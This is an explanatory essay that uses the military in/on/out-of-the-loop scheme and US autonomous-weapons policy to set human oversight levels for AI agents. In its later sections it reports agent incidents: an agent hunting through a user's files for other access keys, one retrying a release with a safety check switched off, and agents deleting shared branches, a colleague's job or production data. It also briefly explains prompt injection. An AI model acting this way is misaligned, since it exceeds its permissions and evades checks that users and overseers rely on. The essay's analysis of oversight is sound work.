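# In, On and Out of the Loop: Using the Military Scheme to Set Human Oversight of AI Agents

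## What in, on and out of the loop mean for weapons

The terms in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop describe a person's role in overseeing a system that can act. A person is in the loop when the system cannot take an action until that person approves it. A person is on the loop when the system acts by itself while that person watches and can stop it. A person is out of the loop when the system acts with no person approving or watching at the time.

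The terms became common in writing about military robots. Software companies and researchers have since used them to describe how much approval AI agents, which are language models that pursue tasks by operating software, need before they act. The military usage is older and is accompanied by a detailed government policy, so many of the arguments over what the terms cover have already taken place in the military context.

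### Where the words come from

The loop was originally an engineer's feedback loop, in which a controller measures something, compares the reading with a goal, makes a correction and measures again. A thermostat does this with room temperature. When a helmsman does it with a ship's heading, a human is part of the loop, and the corrections stop if the helmsman falls asleep. A 1965 NASA review already divided systems by whether a human was in the loop.

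Using a weapon also follows a cycle of finding an object, deciding whether it is a target, attacking it if it is, checking the result and starting again. The best-known general version of such a cycle (observe, orient, decide, act) comes from the US Air Force officer John Boyd, and soldiers call the sequence that ends in an attack the kill chain. A person or a machine can do each step. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security article, treats autonomy as a matter of degree that depends on how much control an operator keeps over how a weapon identifies, tracks and engages a target.

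In a November 2012 report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, the advocacy organization Human Rights Watch divided that range into three categories. Human-in-the-loop weapons select targets and use force only on a human command. Human-on-the-loop weapons do both under the oversight of an operator who can override them, and human-out-of-the-loop weapons do both with no human input or interaction. The report counted an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if its supervision was so limited that the weapon was effectively out of the loop.

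### The Pentagon's three categories

Within days of that report, the US Department of Defense issued its own classification in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). The department reissued the directive in January 2023, and the definitions that follow come from that version. They distinguish weapons by who selects the target, that is, who identifies a particular target or group of targets for attack.

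A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and steer itself to impact. With the AIM-120 air-to-air missile, for example, a fighter pilot picks the aircraft to attack and launches, and the missile homes in. Homing missiles of this kind are semi-autonomous partly because of how people use them. The department relies on the crew's tactics and procedures to make it likely that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view when the seeker switches on.

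An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets itself, but lets operators end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon has malfunctioned. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended US Navy ships against missiles and aircraft since 1980, fits this description in its automatic mode. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a person normally controls the gun directly. When more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator switches on the automatic mode, and the gun engages them faster than any human could. Navy crews have used it in the Red Sea against missiles fired by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen.

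An autonomous weapon system, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator." According to Just Security, the Israeli Harpy, a drone that could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar transmitters as early as the early 1990s, arguably meets that definition. Russia deployed a newer example, the V2U drone, in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence says the V2U can keep operating when jamming cuts off radio control, and it reportedly uses AI to find, choose and strike targets without any operator involvement.

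The 2012 wording differed only in having "human operator" instead of "operator," according to the definition quoted at the time by the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organization. The 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change is less significant than it looks.

The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches each of the three categories to a loop term. The table uses the same matches, with the weapons above as examples.

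| Loop term | The person's part | Nearest category in US policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Selects the target before the weapon attacks it | Semi-autonomous weapon system | AIM-120 missile |
| On the loop | Watches, and can end the engagement | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | Phalanx in automatic mode |
| Out of the loop | Activates the weapon and takes no further part | Autonomous weapon system without operator supervision | Harpy drone |

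The last row includes the words "without operator supervision" because the directive treats operator-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, whereas "on the loop" and "out of the loop" are separate categories. A Phalanx in automatic mode, with a sailor watching and ready to shut it off, is both on the loop and an autonomous weapon system. When a US official mentions autonomous weapons, someone may or may not be supervising them, so a listener who takes "autonomous" to mean "out of the loop" will misunderstand.

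The top row is also only an approximate match. Being in the loop suggests that a person approves each attack as it comes. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person must select the target, but may do so some time earlier and may select a group. The department's examples of a specific group are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships; a general class, such as every tank of one model, is too broad. Just Security tests this boundary with an example in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The definition doesn't make clear whether the swarm may hunt down single tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation. If it may, a machine decides which vehicles were in the group that a human chose.

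A weapon's design doesn't fix its category either. Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop because they can fly an entire mission while a person supervises. But in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, the company's chief executive said the operator still makes the final decision to attack after the drone finds a possible target. That would make it an in-the-loop weapon. The manufacturer of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, says a human operator carries out its strikes, but some analysts concluded from a 2021 United Nations report on its use in Libya that it had attacked autonomously. The same hardware is consistent with either account, so it matters which functions the drone's users have switched on and what they have told their operators to do.

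### What US policy asks of people

US policy does not require a human in the loop before a weapon uses force, though many people, some of them inside the Pentagon, believe it does. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive for the 2023 edition, points out that the words "human in the loop" appear nowhere in it and that the drafters left them out on purpose. Commentators and some officials use the loop terms, as does the Congressional Research Service in its explanation of the policy. The department requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," a phrase that was also in the 2012 directive.

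Horowitz wants the military to deploy more autonomous weapons and sees the mistaken belief as an obstacle, so he has a stake in correcting it. His reading of the directive is still sound, and the Congressional Research Service reached the same conclusion independently of his argument for faster adoption. The belief has persisted nonetheless. In June 2026 a Defense Department official, quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, described the directive as maintaining that a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities."

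Human judgment in the directive's sense can come well before the attack. Horowitz illustrates this with an imagined missile for air combat in a place where jamming blocks all communication. A commander authorizes the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then turns on its seeker, searches for a target with image-recognition software and destroys what it finds. Nobody can overrule it after launch. No person is in the loop in the ordinary sense, because no person approves the particular target. But for Horowitz, the commander and the operator have both exercised judgment, and the commander answers for the result. The Congressional Research Service describes the requirement similarly, saying that people must decide how, when, where and why to employ the weapon but need not control it by hand.

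The directive deliberately leaves "appropriate" undefined. According to Just Security, the US Mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on the setting in which the weapon operates. Horowitz, for example, finds it easier to imagine an autonomous weapon proving itself against ships or aircraft than against individual people, whom it would have to recognize as combatants. He expects an autonomous tank to need a good deal of human oversight for a long time, because it could meet almost any situation on the ground. Critics consider this flexibility a gap. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) faulted the new edition of the directive for leaving the appropriate level unclear, and asked for national law and a treaty that would prohibit some weapons and regulate others.

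A single level of supervision designed for tanks would suit a ship's last-resort gun badly. But an outsider cannot test whether a level is appropriate when nobody has stated what would make it inappropriate. The duties that accompany the phrase are easier to check. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see what state the system is in, and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commanders intended, and otherwise break off or ask an operator for further input. Certain autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. These requirements mainly ensure that identifiable people have made, and will answer for, the decision to use the weapon, not that a person stays at the controls during an attack.

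US policy does use the loop terms in one field, nuclear weapons. Horowitz notes that the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. He finds the wording awkward even there and would drop the loop language for other weapons.

### The Anthropic dispute and the 2026 rewrite

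In 2026 these definitions became the subject of a public fight. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department had announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, in July 2025. It later asked the companies to allow their models to serve "all lawful purposes." Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its rules but refused two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense but said today's AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them.

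On February 27, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, bar defense contractors from working with it, and stop using its products within six months. Anthropic went to court on March 9. A district court in California granted a preliminary injunction on March 26, but a federal appeals court denied the company a stay on April 8. According to the Congressional Research Service, that denial undid the injunction.

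The dispute was over what the department would be allowed to do with Claude in the future. As of April 2026, nobody had publicly reported the department using Claude, or any comparable model, inside an autonomous weapon. The military's reported use of Claude was closer to staff work. NOTUS reported that AI systems of this kind help troops identify likely targets, and that Claude reportedly helped organize 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US campaign against Iran. Software that suggests targets for a person to choose from looks semi-autonomous at most, but the right label is less clear when it suggests hundreds of targets at a time. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the targeting software as a weapon system in its own right, because target selection now happens in that software as well as in the drone or missile.

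On June 5, 2026, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and called for yearly reviews after that. The stated reason was "to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems," according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that many observers saw this rule as a response to Anthropic.

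Congress was meanwhile moving to put the human-judgment standard into law. On June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes it as stressing human judgment and ultimate human responsibility while largely endorsing autonomous weapons. According to NOTUS, the bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless the process includes appropriate levels of human judgment. The drafters did not specify what that judgment would involve, so the law would keep the old phrase without clarifying it.

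The 90 days ran out at the start of September, and a commentator wrote that week in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* that the window was closing. By early December 2026 no public report of a new version had appeared, so the January 2023 definitions are the latest publicly available. The lack of a report is weak evidence that no new version exists, because the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive, as DefenseScoop noted. A 2023 law requires it to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change, but the notice need not be made public immediately.

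### AI agents, tool calls and permission prompts

Directive 3000.09 governs weapon systems but excludes autonomous cyber capabilities. It does not bind a company that uses an AI agent to handle its email or accounts. Only the vocabulary carries over to AI agents, and applying it requires a few terms for how agents act.

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools. Because the model itself can only write, it acts by writing a request in a fixed format, for instance to search a mailbox for a given word. An ordinary program around the model reads the request, carries it out and returns the result as more text. Each such action is a tool call. The model reads the result and writes its next request, and so on until the task is finished or someone stops it.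 Because the surrounding program, not the model, carries out the call, a natural place to put a person is between the request and its execution. A permission prompt is a request for a person to approve one tool call before it runs.

Suppose a kettle arrives broken and its owner asks an agent to get the money back. The agent makes one tool call to search the owner's mailbox for the receipt and another to open the shop's returns page, where it learns that the shop wants a written complaint and the kettle itself. It drafts the complaint and calls the email tool to send it. Then it tries to book a courier with the owner's saved card, and a permission prompt appears on the owner's screen, showing the courier's name and the price, with buttons to approve or refuse. The booking does not go ahead until the owner answers.

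If every tool call waits for the owner's approval, the owner is in the loop. If the agent works while the owner watches and can stop it, the owner is on the loop. An owner who starts the task and leaves for the day is out of the loop. The agent's oversight level is the rule that determines which actions need approval, which a person watches and which run freely, and it can vary by action. For the kettle complaint, the owner might let the agent search the mailbox unwatched, watch it send the complaint, and require approval before it moves any money.

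## Deciding which decision the person supervises

The owner of the broken kettle could be out of the loop for the mailbox search and in the loop for the courier payment within the same hour, so neither label would describe the agent as a whole. Anyone who sets an oversight level therefore has to first name the decision that a person will supervise. Writers on weapons have argued for years about how to do this, because people and machines make many decisions during a single attack.

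### Drawing the loop around a missile

In the magazine Providence in November 2024, US defense official Joseph Chapa described how a pilot fires an AIM-120 missile, also called the AMRAAM (advanced medium-range air-to-air missile). The pilot uses the aircraft's radar to find an object in the air, works out that it is hostile, and releases the missile. The missile then flies on its own to a set region of the sky, switches on its radar, finds the object again and calculates the best path for hitting it. The same shot can correctly be described as having a human in the loop, if the loop includes the pilot's decision to shoot, or out of the loop, if it covers only the choice of a path to the target.

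In *The End of the Loop*, the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) briefly reports another of Chapa's examples. Chapa applied the "mother of all briefings," General Norman Schwarzkopf's account of the 1991 campaign against Iraq, to an imagined swarm of autonomous drones, and argued that the swarm could count as in, on or out of the loop. One way to get all three labels is to consider a different decision for each. The commander is in the loop for the order to attack, the staff who follow the attack on a screen and can call it off are on the loop, and people are out of the loop when each drone chooses a vehicle.

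Adding more labels doesn't solve the problem. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a training card for project teams in the UK Ministry of Defence, lists six positions for the human: in, on, over, beside, out of and after the loop. The card warns that the meaning of all six depends on how narrowly or broadly someone draws the loop.

A British armed forces minister has argued both that there "must be a human in the loop" and that it must be possible to "take the human out of the loop when required." The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* treats these demands as contradictory. They may be, but they would be compatible if the minister was referring to a different decision in each, and neither quotation specifies one.

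### One database, four layers

Suppose an engineer at an online shop tells an agent to move the customer database to a new server. The agent writes a plan: copy the tables, compare the copies with the originals, connect the website to the new server, and delete what is left on the old one. The agent needs the engineer's approval before it can start, and the engineer approves the plan.

Carrying out the plan takes 140 commands. The main agent issues 80 of them while the engineer watches, with a stop button within reach. It splits the rest of the work among three helper AI agents, giving each its part in writing. Their 60 commands run in the background, and nobody looks at them until the job is finished. One helper is assigned to clear the old server.

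Real agents have gone wrong on jobs like this. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes an internal log of incidents with AI agents. In one, an agent attempted migrations (changes to how a database is organized) on a production database, the live one a business depends on. The user had not intended this.

| Layer | What is at stake | The engineer's part | Label |
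|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction | Whether to move the database at all | Gives the order | In the loop |
| The plan | Which steps to take, and in what order | Approves it before work starts | In the loop |
| The main agent's 80 commands | How to carry out each step | Watches, and can stop the agent | On the loop |
| The helpers' 60 commands | How to carry out the delegated steps, including what to delete | Sees the result afterward | Out of the loop |

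All three labels apply at once, so a salesperson for the agent could truthfully tell the shop that a human is in the loop, even though nobody was in the loop when the tables were deleted. A shop manager who wants to know whether someone will check before customer records are permanently deleted can find the answer in the bottom row.

The labels can also change during the work, as the UK training card notes about military operations. If the engineer goes to lunch after the main agent's fiftieth command, the remaining 30 commands move from on the loop to out of the loop, even though nobody has changed a setting.

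### DiNapoli's case against the loop

DiNapoli thinks the Pentagon should stop using loop language for AI, for four reasons. One is that people cannot agree on where a loop begins and ends. A driver using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead, is in the loop if the process includes steering and switching the system on, but on the loop if the process is only the control of speed and distance.

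The US Air Force is developing a "loyal wingman," an uncrewed aircraft that would fly alongside a crewed fighter. Former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall has compared the pilot's job to calling plays in football. DiNapoli finds no agreement on whether that puts the pilot in, on or out of the loop. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considers a person who only gives the initial order to be out of the loop. In *The Centaur's Dilemma*, James Baker considers a human to be in the loop of every AI system, because people write the code and decide to deploy it. The engineer would be in the loop for all 140 commands under Baker's definition and for none under Rasmussen's. DiNapoli expects the human's role to become harder to classify as general-purpose AI replaces single-purpose tools.

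DiNapoli also objects that the terms set no standard for the quality of a person's involvement. Someone who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on is as much in the loop as someone who studies the target. The US Army's C-RAM gun shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. Its operator usually has only a short time to certify each target before the gun fires. A former operator said the job starts to reach the limits of human reaction.

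DiNapoli draws on the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who list nine roles that a human in the loop may play, from correcting a system's errors to being a "warm body" whose job someone wanted to preserve. An engineer who approves the database plan without reading it is therefore "in the loop", as is one who spends an hour on it. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 93 percent of its permission prompts, but we can't tell from that figure alone how many they have read.

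Loop language also draws attention away from choices that people made earlier. In August 2017 the US destroyer John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and later charged the captain with homicide. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. Control of the steering had passed from one station on the bridge to another without the crew intending it, which confused them. Considering only the people on the bridge leaves out those who designed the screens. In the database example, someone at the company that built the agent decided that the helpers' commands would run out of sight. If records were lost, an inquiry into only the engineer's conduct would miss that decision.

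DiNapoli's last objection is that a loop poorly represents how people and machines work together. The phrase describes the machine's process first and then the human's place beside it. Chapa makes the same objection in Providence and would instead define the human's task first, then ask where a machine could help.

DiNapoli prefers to speak of hybrid systems, in which many people and machines contribute to a result. At a US Army demonstration in 2020, a ground station called TITAN compiled data from many sources. A program called Prometheus recognized threats in that data and produced coordinates, and another called FIRESTORM matched targets with weapons. A person who approves an attack at the end of such a chain is in the loop for the attack, but the software has already narrowed the options. None of the three systems is a weapon, so Directive 3000.09 does not govern them. DiNapoli proposes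 asking whether a human can still understand and shape a system's outcomes, instead of whether a human is in the loop.

### Fixing one decision

Scharre and Horowitz answered much of this a decade earlier in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015). They use the loop terms to describe a person's relation to a machine for one function at a time, and they consider it meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task. A toaster and a land mine both have the human out of the loop once someone has set them going, and the difference that matters is that one makes toast and the other blows something up. They also report that a US defense advisory board had abandoned the idea of general "levels of autonomy" because different writers' levels rarely matched.

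In an April presentation to a United Nations meeting, CNAS (2015), a Washington research institute, recommended asking of every task whether a person does it, a machine does it under supervision, or a machine does it with no one able to intervene. A self-driving car, for example, may steer, change lanes and pick the route on its own, but a passenger has presumably chosen the destination.

This settles the AMRAAM case. The pilot is in the loop for the launch and out of it for the homing. Baker and Rasmussen disagree because they are talking about different decisions. DiNapoli partly concedes the point, allowing that loops may be useful for describing a single, well-defined cycle of decisions. A project with 140 commands contains many such cycles, and each can have its own label.

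Naming the decision a person supervises doesn't answer the objection about quality, because it doesn't make the person think about that decision. It also creates a new problem, because whoever names the decision can choose one that makes the oversight look good. A vendor will be tempted to name the plan and leave out the helpers. A table like the one above can include rows for designers' choices, but only if someone thinks to add them. Crootof and colleagues defined a human in the loop as a person involved in "a single, particular decision," to capture what regulators often seem to mean, but they called the definition narrow and misleading because it obscures everyone else who contributed to the result.

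These are good reasons to label several decisions instead of one, but weaker reasons to give up labeling, because DiNapoli's alternative needs the same preliminary work. Before asking whether the engineer can understand and shape the outcome, one has to say whether the outcome is moving the database or losing particular tables.

### Whether agents select and engage

For weapons, the key decision is already defined in US policy. Scharre and Horowitz list about ten tasks in an attack, including tracking possible targets, aiming, timing the shot and detonation, but Horowitz explains that the categories in the US directive depend on who selects and engages the target. A weapon does harm by applying force, and selecting the target determines what it applies force to.

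Agents can do harm in many more ways, because they delete, pay, publish, send messages and change who has access to what. The nearest equivalent to "select and engage" is choosing an object and an action on it that is hard to reverse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, describes a similar idea, in which an automated reviewer examines tool calls to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. In the database job, deleting the old tables fits that description, while comparing two copies does not. Connecting the website to the new server falls in between. The engineer can easily switch it back in the first minute, but after a day of sales, switching back would leave new orders behind on the new server.

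Some of the incidents Anthropic describes fit the weapons pattern badly. One agent failed to log in partway through a task and began searching the user's files for other access keys. It had destroyed nothing and had no target in any ordinary sense, but the keys might have belonged to a different job, and Anthropic's reviewer is meant to block such a search. Another agent tried to release a piece of software, failed an automatic safety check, and tried again with the check switched off. The release was part of the job, but the agent chose the method itself, and the danger came from that choice.

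Commands are also an unreliable unit for counting decisions. An agent can join several commands and run them as one, or write a short program and run it with a single command. Command 131 of the 140 might run a program that deletes every table on the old server, and an engineer watching the screen would see only one line. Anthropic has its reviewer treat a joined chain as one action and look inside any program the agent has written.

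No pair of verbs identifies the decision a person should supervise for agents the way "select and engage" does for weapons. Instead, the person setting the oversight level can write a full sentence for each risky action, stating the action, its object and any condition on the method: "The agent may not delete these twelve tables until a person has approved it and the copies have passed the comparison." If they cannot name the object, they have not yet identified the decision to be supervised.

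### How specific an approval has to be

The directive is most useful to people who supervise agents for how it treats the object of a decision, meaning what the person selects. The Department of Defense accepts a particular formation of tanks as a "specific target group," but not a model of tank. A commander who picks a formation has picked the tanks in it, even without counting them. If the commander picks only a model, the weapon has to find tanks of that model and select which ones to attack, which is target selection in the directive's terms.

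An approval can be specific when a person gives it but no longer specific by the time the machine acts. In the Just Security case, a tank formation scatters before the drone swarm sent to attack it arrives. Letting the drones hunt for single tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgment, even if they stayed inside the area the commander had assigned. It is also unclear whether the commander who approved the attack on the formation would be accountable for any unlawful strikes that followed.

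Approving the deletion of two named files is like selecting two particular tanks. Approving "clean up old files" is more like selecting a model of tank, because the agent has to work out what counts as old and where to look. One of Anthropic's incidents was similar. A user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches," which are separate lines of work in a software project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a search pattern to select some of them, and issued a command to delete those. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

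Another user said "cancel my job." The agent searched a shared group of computers, chose the running job with the most similar name, and tried to delete it, though it could have been a colleague's. The user meant one specific job, but the agent decided which job that was. Anthropic adapted these cases from its log as illustrations, so they show how the mistake happens but not how often.

Anthropic instructs its automated reviewer to treat whatever an agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user agrees to it. Under that rule, "clean up my branches" does not authorize a batch of deletions. Automated reviewers still misjudge what a user has agreed to. Nobody could apply the rule to every choice an agent makes, since the database agent and its helpers chose nearly all of the 140 commands themselves. But the rule makes sense for choices like the one in the plan's last step, "delete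 what is left on the old server."

When the engineer approved that step, the old server held twelve customer tables. During the copying, a colleague in payroll stored two more tables there, so the helper assigned to clear the server now finds fourteen. Read literally, the approval covers all fourteen, but the engineer had seen only twelve. This is the reverse of the scattered formation, as if unrelated vehicles had joined the tanks after the strike was approved. The helper will have trouble noticing the problem because it receives the main agent's instruction in place of a user's message, which, as Anthropic points out, makes the task look fully authorized.

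The engineer could have approved a list of the twelve names instead of the phrase "what is left." Just before the deletion, an ordinary program could then compare the list with the server and stop for the engineer's input if it found anything not on the list. This resembles the directive's rule that a weapon unable to finish an engagement as intended must break off or get input from an operator. The check is far easier for software because each table on a server can have a unique name, whereas a drone has to judge from sensor data whether a tank under a tree belonged to the original formation.

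Even with a list of names, the engineer may approve a harmful deletion. Someone may have added records to one of the twelve tables after the copying finished. The table's name would still match, but deleting it would destroy the only copy of those records. Or the engineer may approve deleting a table without knowing that the accounts department uses it for a monthly report, and the department would find out only when the report failed at the end of the month.

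## Choosing an oversight level for each kind of action

Naming the decision doesn't settle how closely a person should supervise it. The engineer moving the database could approve every deletion, watch the deletions happen or let them run overnight, and needs a reason to treat deleting a table differently from comparing two copies. Paragraph 1.2.d of Directive 3000.09 contains tests for a similar choice, namely which weapons can skip the extra approval from senior officials.

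### How the directive sorts weapons

The Department of Defense exempts four kinds of weapon.

| Exempt weapon | Operator's part | Target | Purpose | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode | Selects the target | Any | Any | Any |
| Defense of bases with people in them, or of crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles | Supervises | Equipment only | Local defense against very fast or very large attacks | Any |
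| Defense of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Supervises | Equipment only | Defending the vehicle or vessel | Any |
| Non-lethal autonomous weapon | None required | Equipment only | Any | Non-lethal and non-kinetic (no blast or projectile) |

Whether a weapon needs the extra approval depends on more than its autonomy, as the last row shows. A device that stalls boat engines with radio waves could be exempt even if it chose its boats with nobody watching, while a gun that picks out people as targets needs the approval even when an operator sits beside it, ready to switch it off.

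The Phalanx in automatic mode qualifies for the exemption because a sailor supervises it, it shoots at missiles, it protects a ship with a crew aboard, and the missiles come too fast for the crew to respond manually. The exemption would no longer apply if the Navy used the same gun to hunt patrol boats along an enemy coast. Before commanders use an exempt weapon outside its exemption, they must get the approval that the exemption waived. A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes counts as autonomous, whichever mode its crew uses.

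Both rules suit software. If anyone can switch off a coding agent's permission prompts, the engineer should grade the agent as if the prompts were off. If the sales department borrows the agent, someone should grade it again for the new work.

The exemptions have weak points too. The one for uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023, and Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that its word "defending" could cover almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory. For example, a robot dog carrying supplies could have a cannon that fires by itself, and it could fight enemy tanks if it wandered near them. The cannon would officially be targeting equipment, even though tanks usually have people inside.

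The 2023 edition also lets an operator supervise a defensive weapon remotely over a network. Breaking Defense reads this as allowing the weapon to fire even if the network fails and the operator can no longer see or stop it. That could save a base whose communications an enemy has jammed, but it could also kill people if the weapon fires in error, as Patriot missile launchers did in 2003. A weapon that is exempt because someone supervises it would then be firing unsupervised. Tests for agents should therefore rely on facts that someone can check when the agent acts, and as little as possible on a purpose declared beforehand.

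### What the directive never graded

The department has never applied these tests to AI agents in general. The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and every system that is not a weapon. It therefore does not cover a program that breaks into an enemy's network, which is a cyberspace capability, or an agent that orders spare parts for the Army, which does not use force. These exclusions are not findings that the software is safe to run without human oversight.

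Some military agents are harder to categorize. Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step actions and propose courses of action to commanders. According to Just Security, it is unclear where such systems would fall in the Pentagon's categories. If an agent draws up the plan and a person then picks the missile's target, the missile counts as semi-autonomous, but the agent itself gets no category.

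### Four tests for an agent's actions

The directive doesn't explain its choice of tests, but we can infer likely reasons. An army can usually replace equipment but can't reverse a death. Local defense keeps a weapon's effects close to the thing it protects. An operator who selects a target has asked for that particular attack. For an agent, the same concerns lead to four questions. Can someone undo the action? Does it reach outside the user's own systems? Whose data or money does it touch? How explicitly did someone request it?

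Most of these questions also appear in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, published as a guide for organizations. The country's digital ministry, MDDI, announced the first version in January in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

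Some actions are easier to undo than others. In IMDA's example, an agent that schedules meetings can reschedule them after a mistake, but an email sent to someone outside the organization is hard to take back. Actions that create obligations, such as agreeing to a contract or a sale, are also hard to undo.

The guide describes how Dayos, a Singapore company that sells automation software, uses an agent for its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60 percent of requests, such as password resets and access requests, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. For another 30 percent, such as corrections to the way two systems exchange data, the agent works out a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent is not allowed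 to handle the remaining 10 percent, which includes security changes.

Dayos classes password resets as fully reversible, which overstates how easily they can be undone. Suppose the agent resets an employee's password for an impostor and an auditor finds the mistake a week later. The company can reset the password again, but the impostor may already have copied the employee's files, and nobody can take back the copies. When a company asks whether an action can be undone, it has to consider what the action makes possible. The case reports that the company saves $121,000 a year on software licenses but gives no error rate, so it is better evidence that a company can sort its actions this way than that the sorting works.

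An agent with access to systems outside the user's own creates risks through what it sends and what it reads. It may leak data by sending it to another company's service, or disrupt that service with too many requests. Even an agent that only reads outside material is exposed to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or message to divert the agent from its user's task. For this reason IMDA lists access to external systems both among the factors that make a mistake more harmful and among those that make one more likely.

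The question about data and money matters because a person can accept a risk to their own property but not to someone else's. The user who said "cancel my job" could have accepted the risk of losing the wrong job if every job on the shared computers had been theirs. But the agent nearly deleted a job belonging to a colleague, who had not agreed to that risk.

How explicitly someone requested an action depends on whose request counts. In customer service, the shop deploys the agent, but the customer gives it most of its instructions. "Refund my kettle" is an explicit request, but it comes from the person who would receive the money. For spending the shop's money, the request that counts is the shop's own, usually a written refund policy.

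### What finer scales add

The answers to these questions vary by degree, and three loop terms may look too coarse to match them. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out a finer scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of underwater robots that people operated from a distance. Some steps needed corrections faster than a picture could reach the operator and a command could travel back, so a computer had to make them. The scale lists ten ways to divide a single step between a person and a computer.

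Later writers usually shorten the original three-page table. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) give a well-known short version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts on its own and then reports to the person, always at level 7, only on request at level 8 and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

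Levels 2 to 5 all put the person in the loop but require different amounts of thought. An employee who must choose between a refund, a replacement and a repair has to consider the complaint, while one who sees only "Refund $80?" can click yes without reading it. Levels 7 to 9 all leave the person out of the loop if nobody is watching, but a shop that gets a report of every refund will find a mistake sooner than one that has to ask for reports.

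Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, instead grade the user's role over a whole task. In their example, a user asks an agent for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy. The agent has the same model and tools at all five levels.

As an operator, the user plans the research and asks the agent for help, such as summarizing a report. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over its part at any time. A consultant lets the agent do the planning and comments on it. The consultant can pause the agent but may have no way to take over. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. An observer can only read the agent's activity log and press an emergency off switch.

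The loop terms leave out much of this. A consultant and an approver may both answer the agent's questions, but the agent might ask a consultant what the final report should contain and ask an approver to confirm a format it has already picked. The scale helps less in deciding which actions need a person. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have trouble telling which of its actions are consequential, and their approver level depends on the agent being able to do this.

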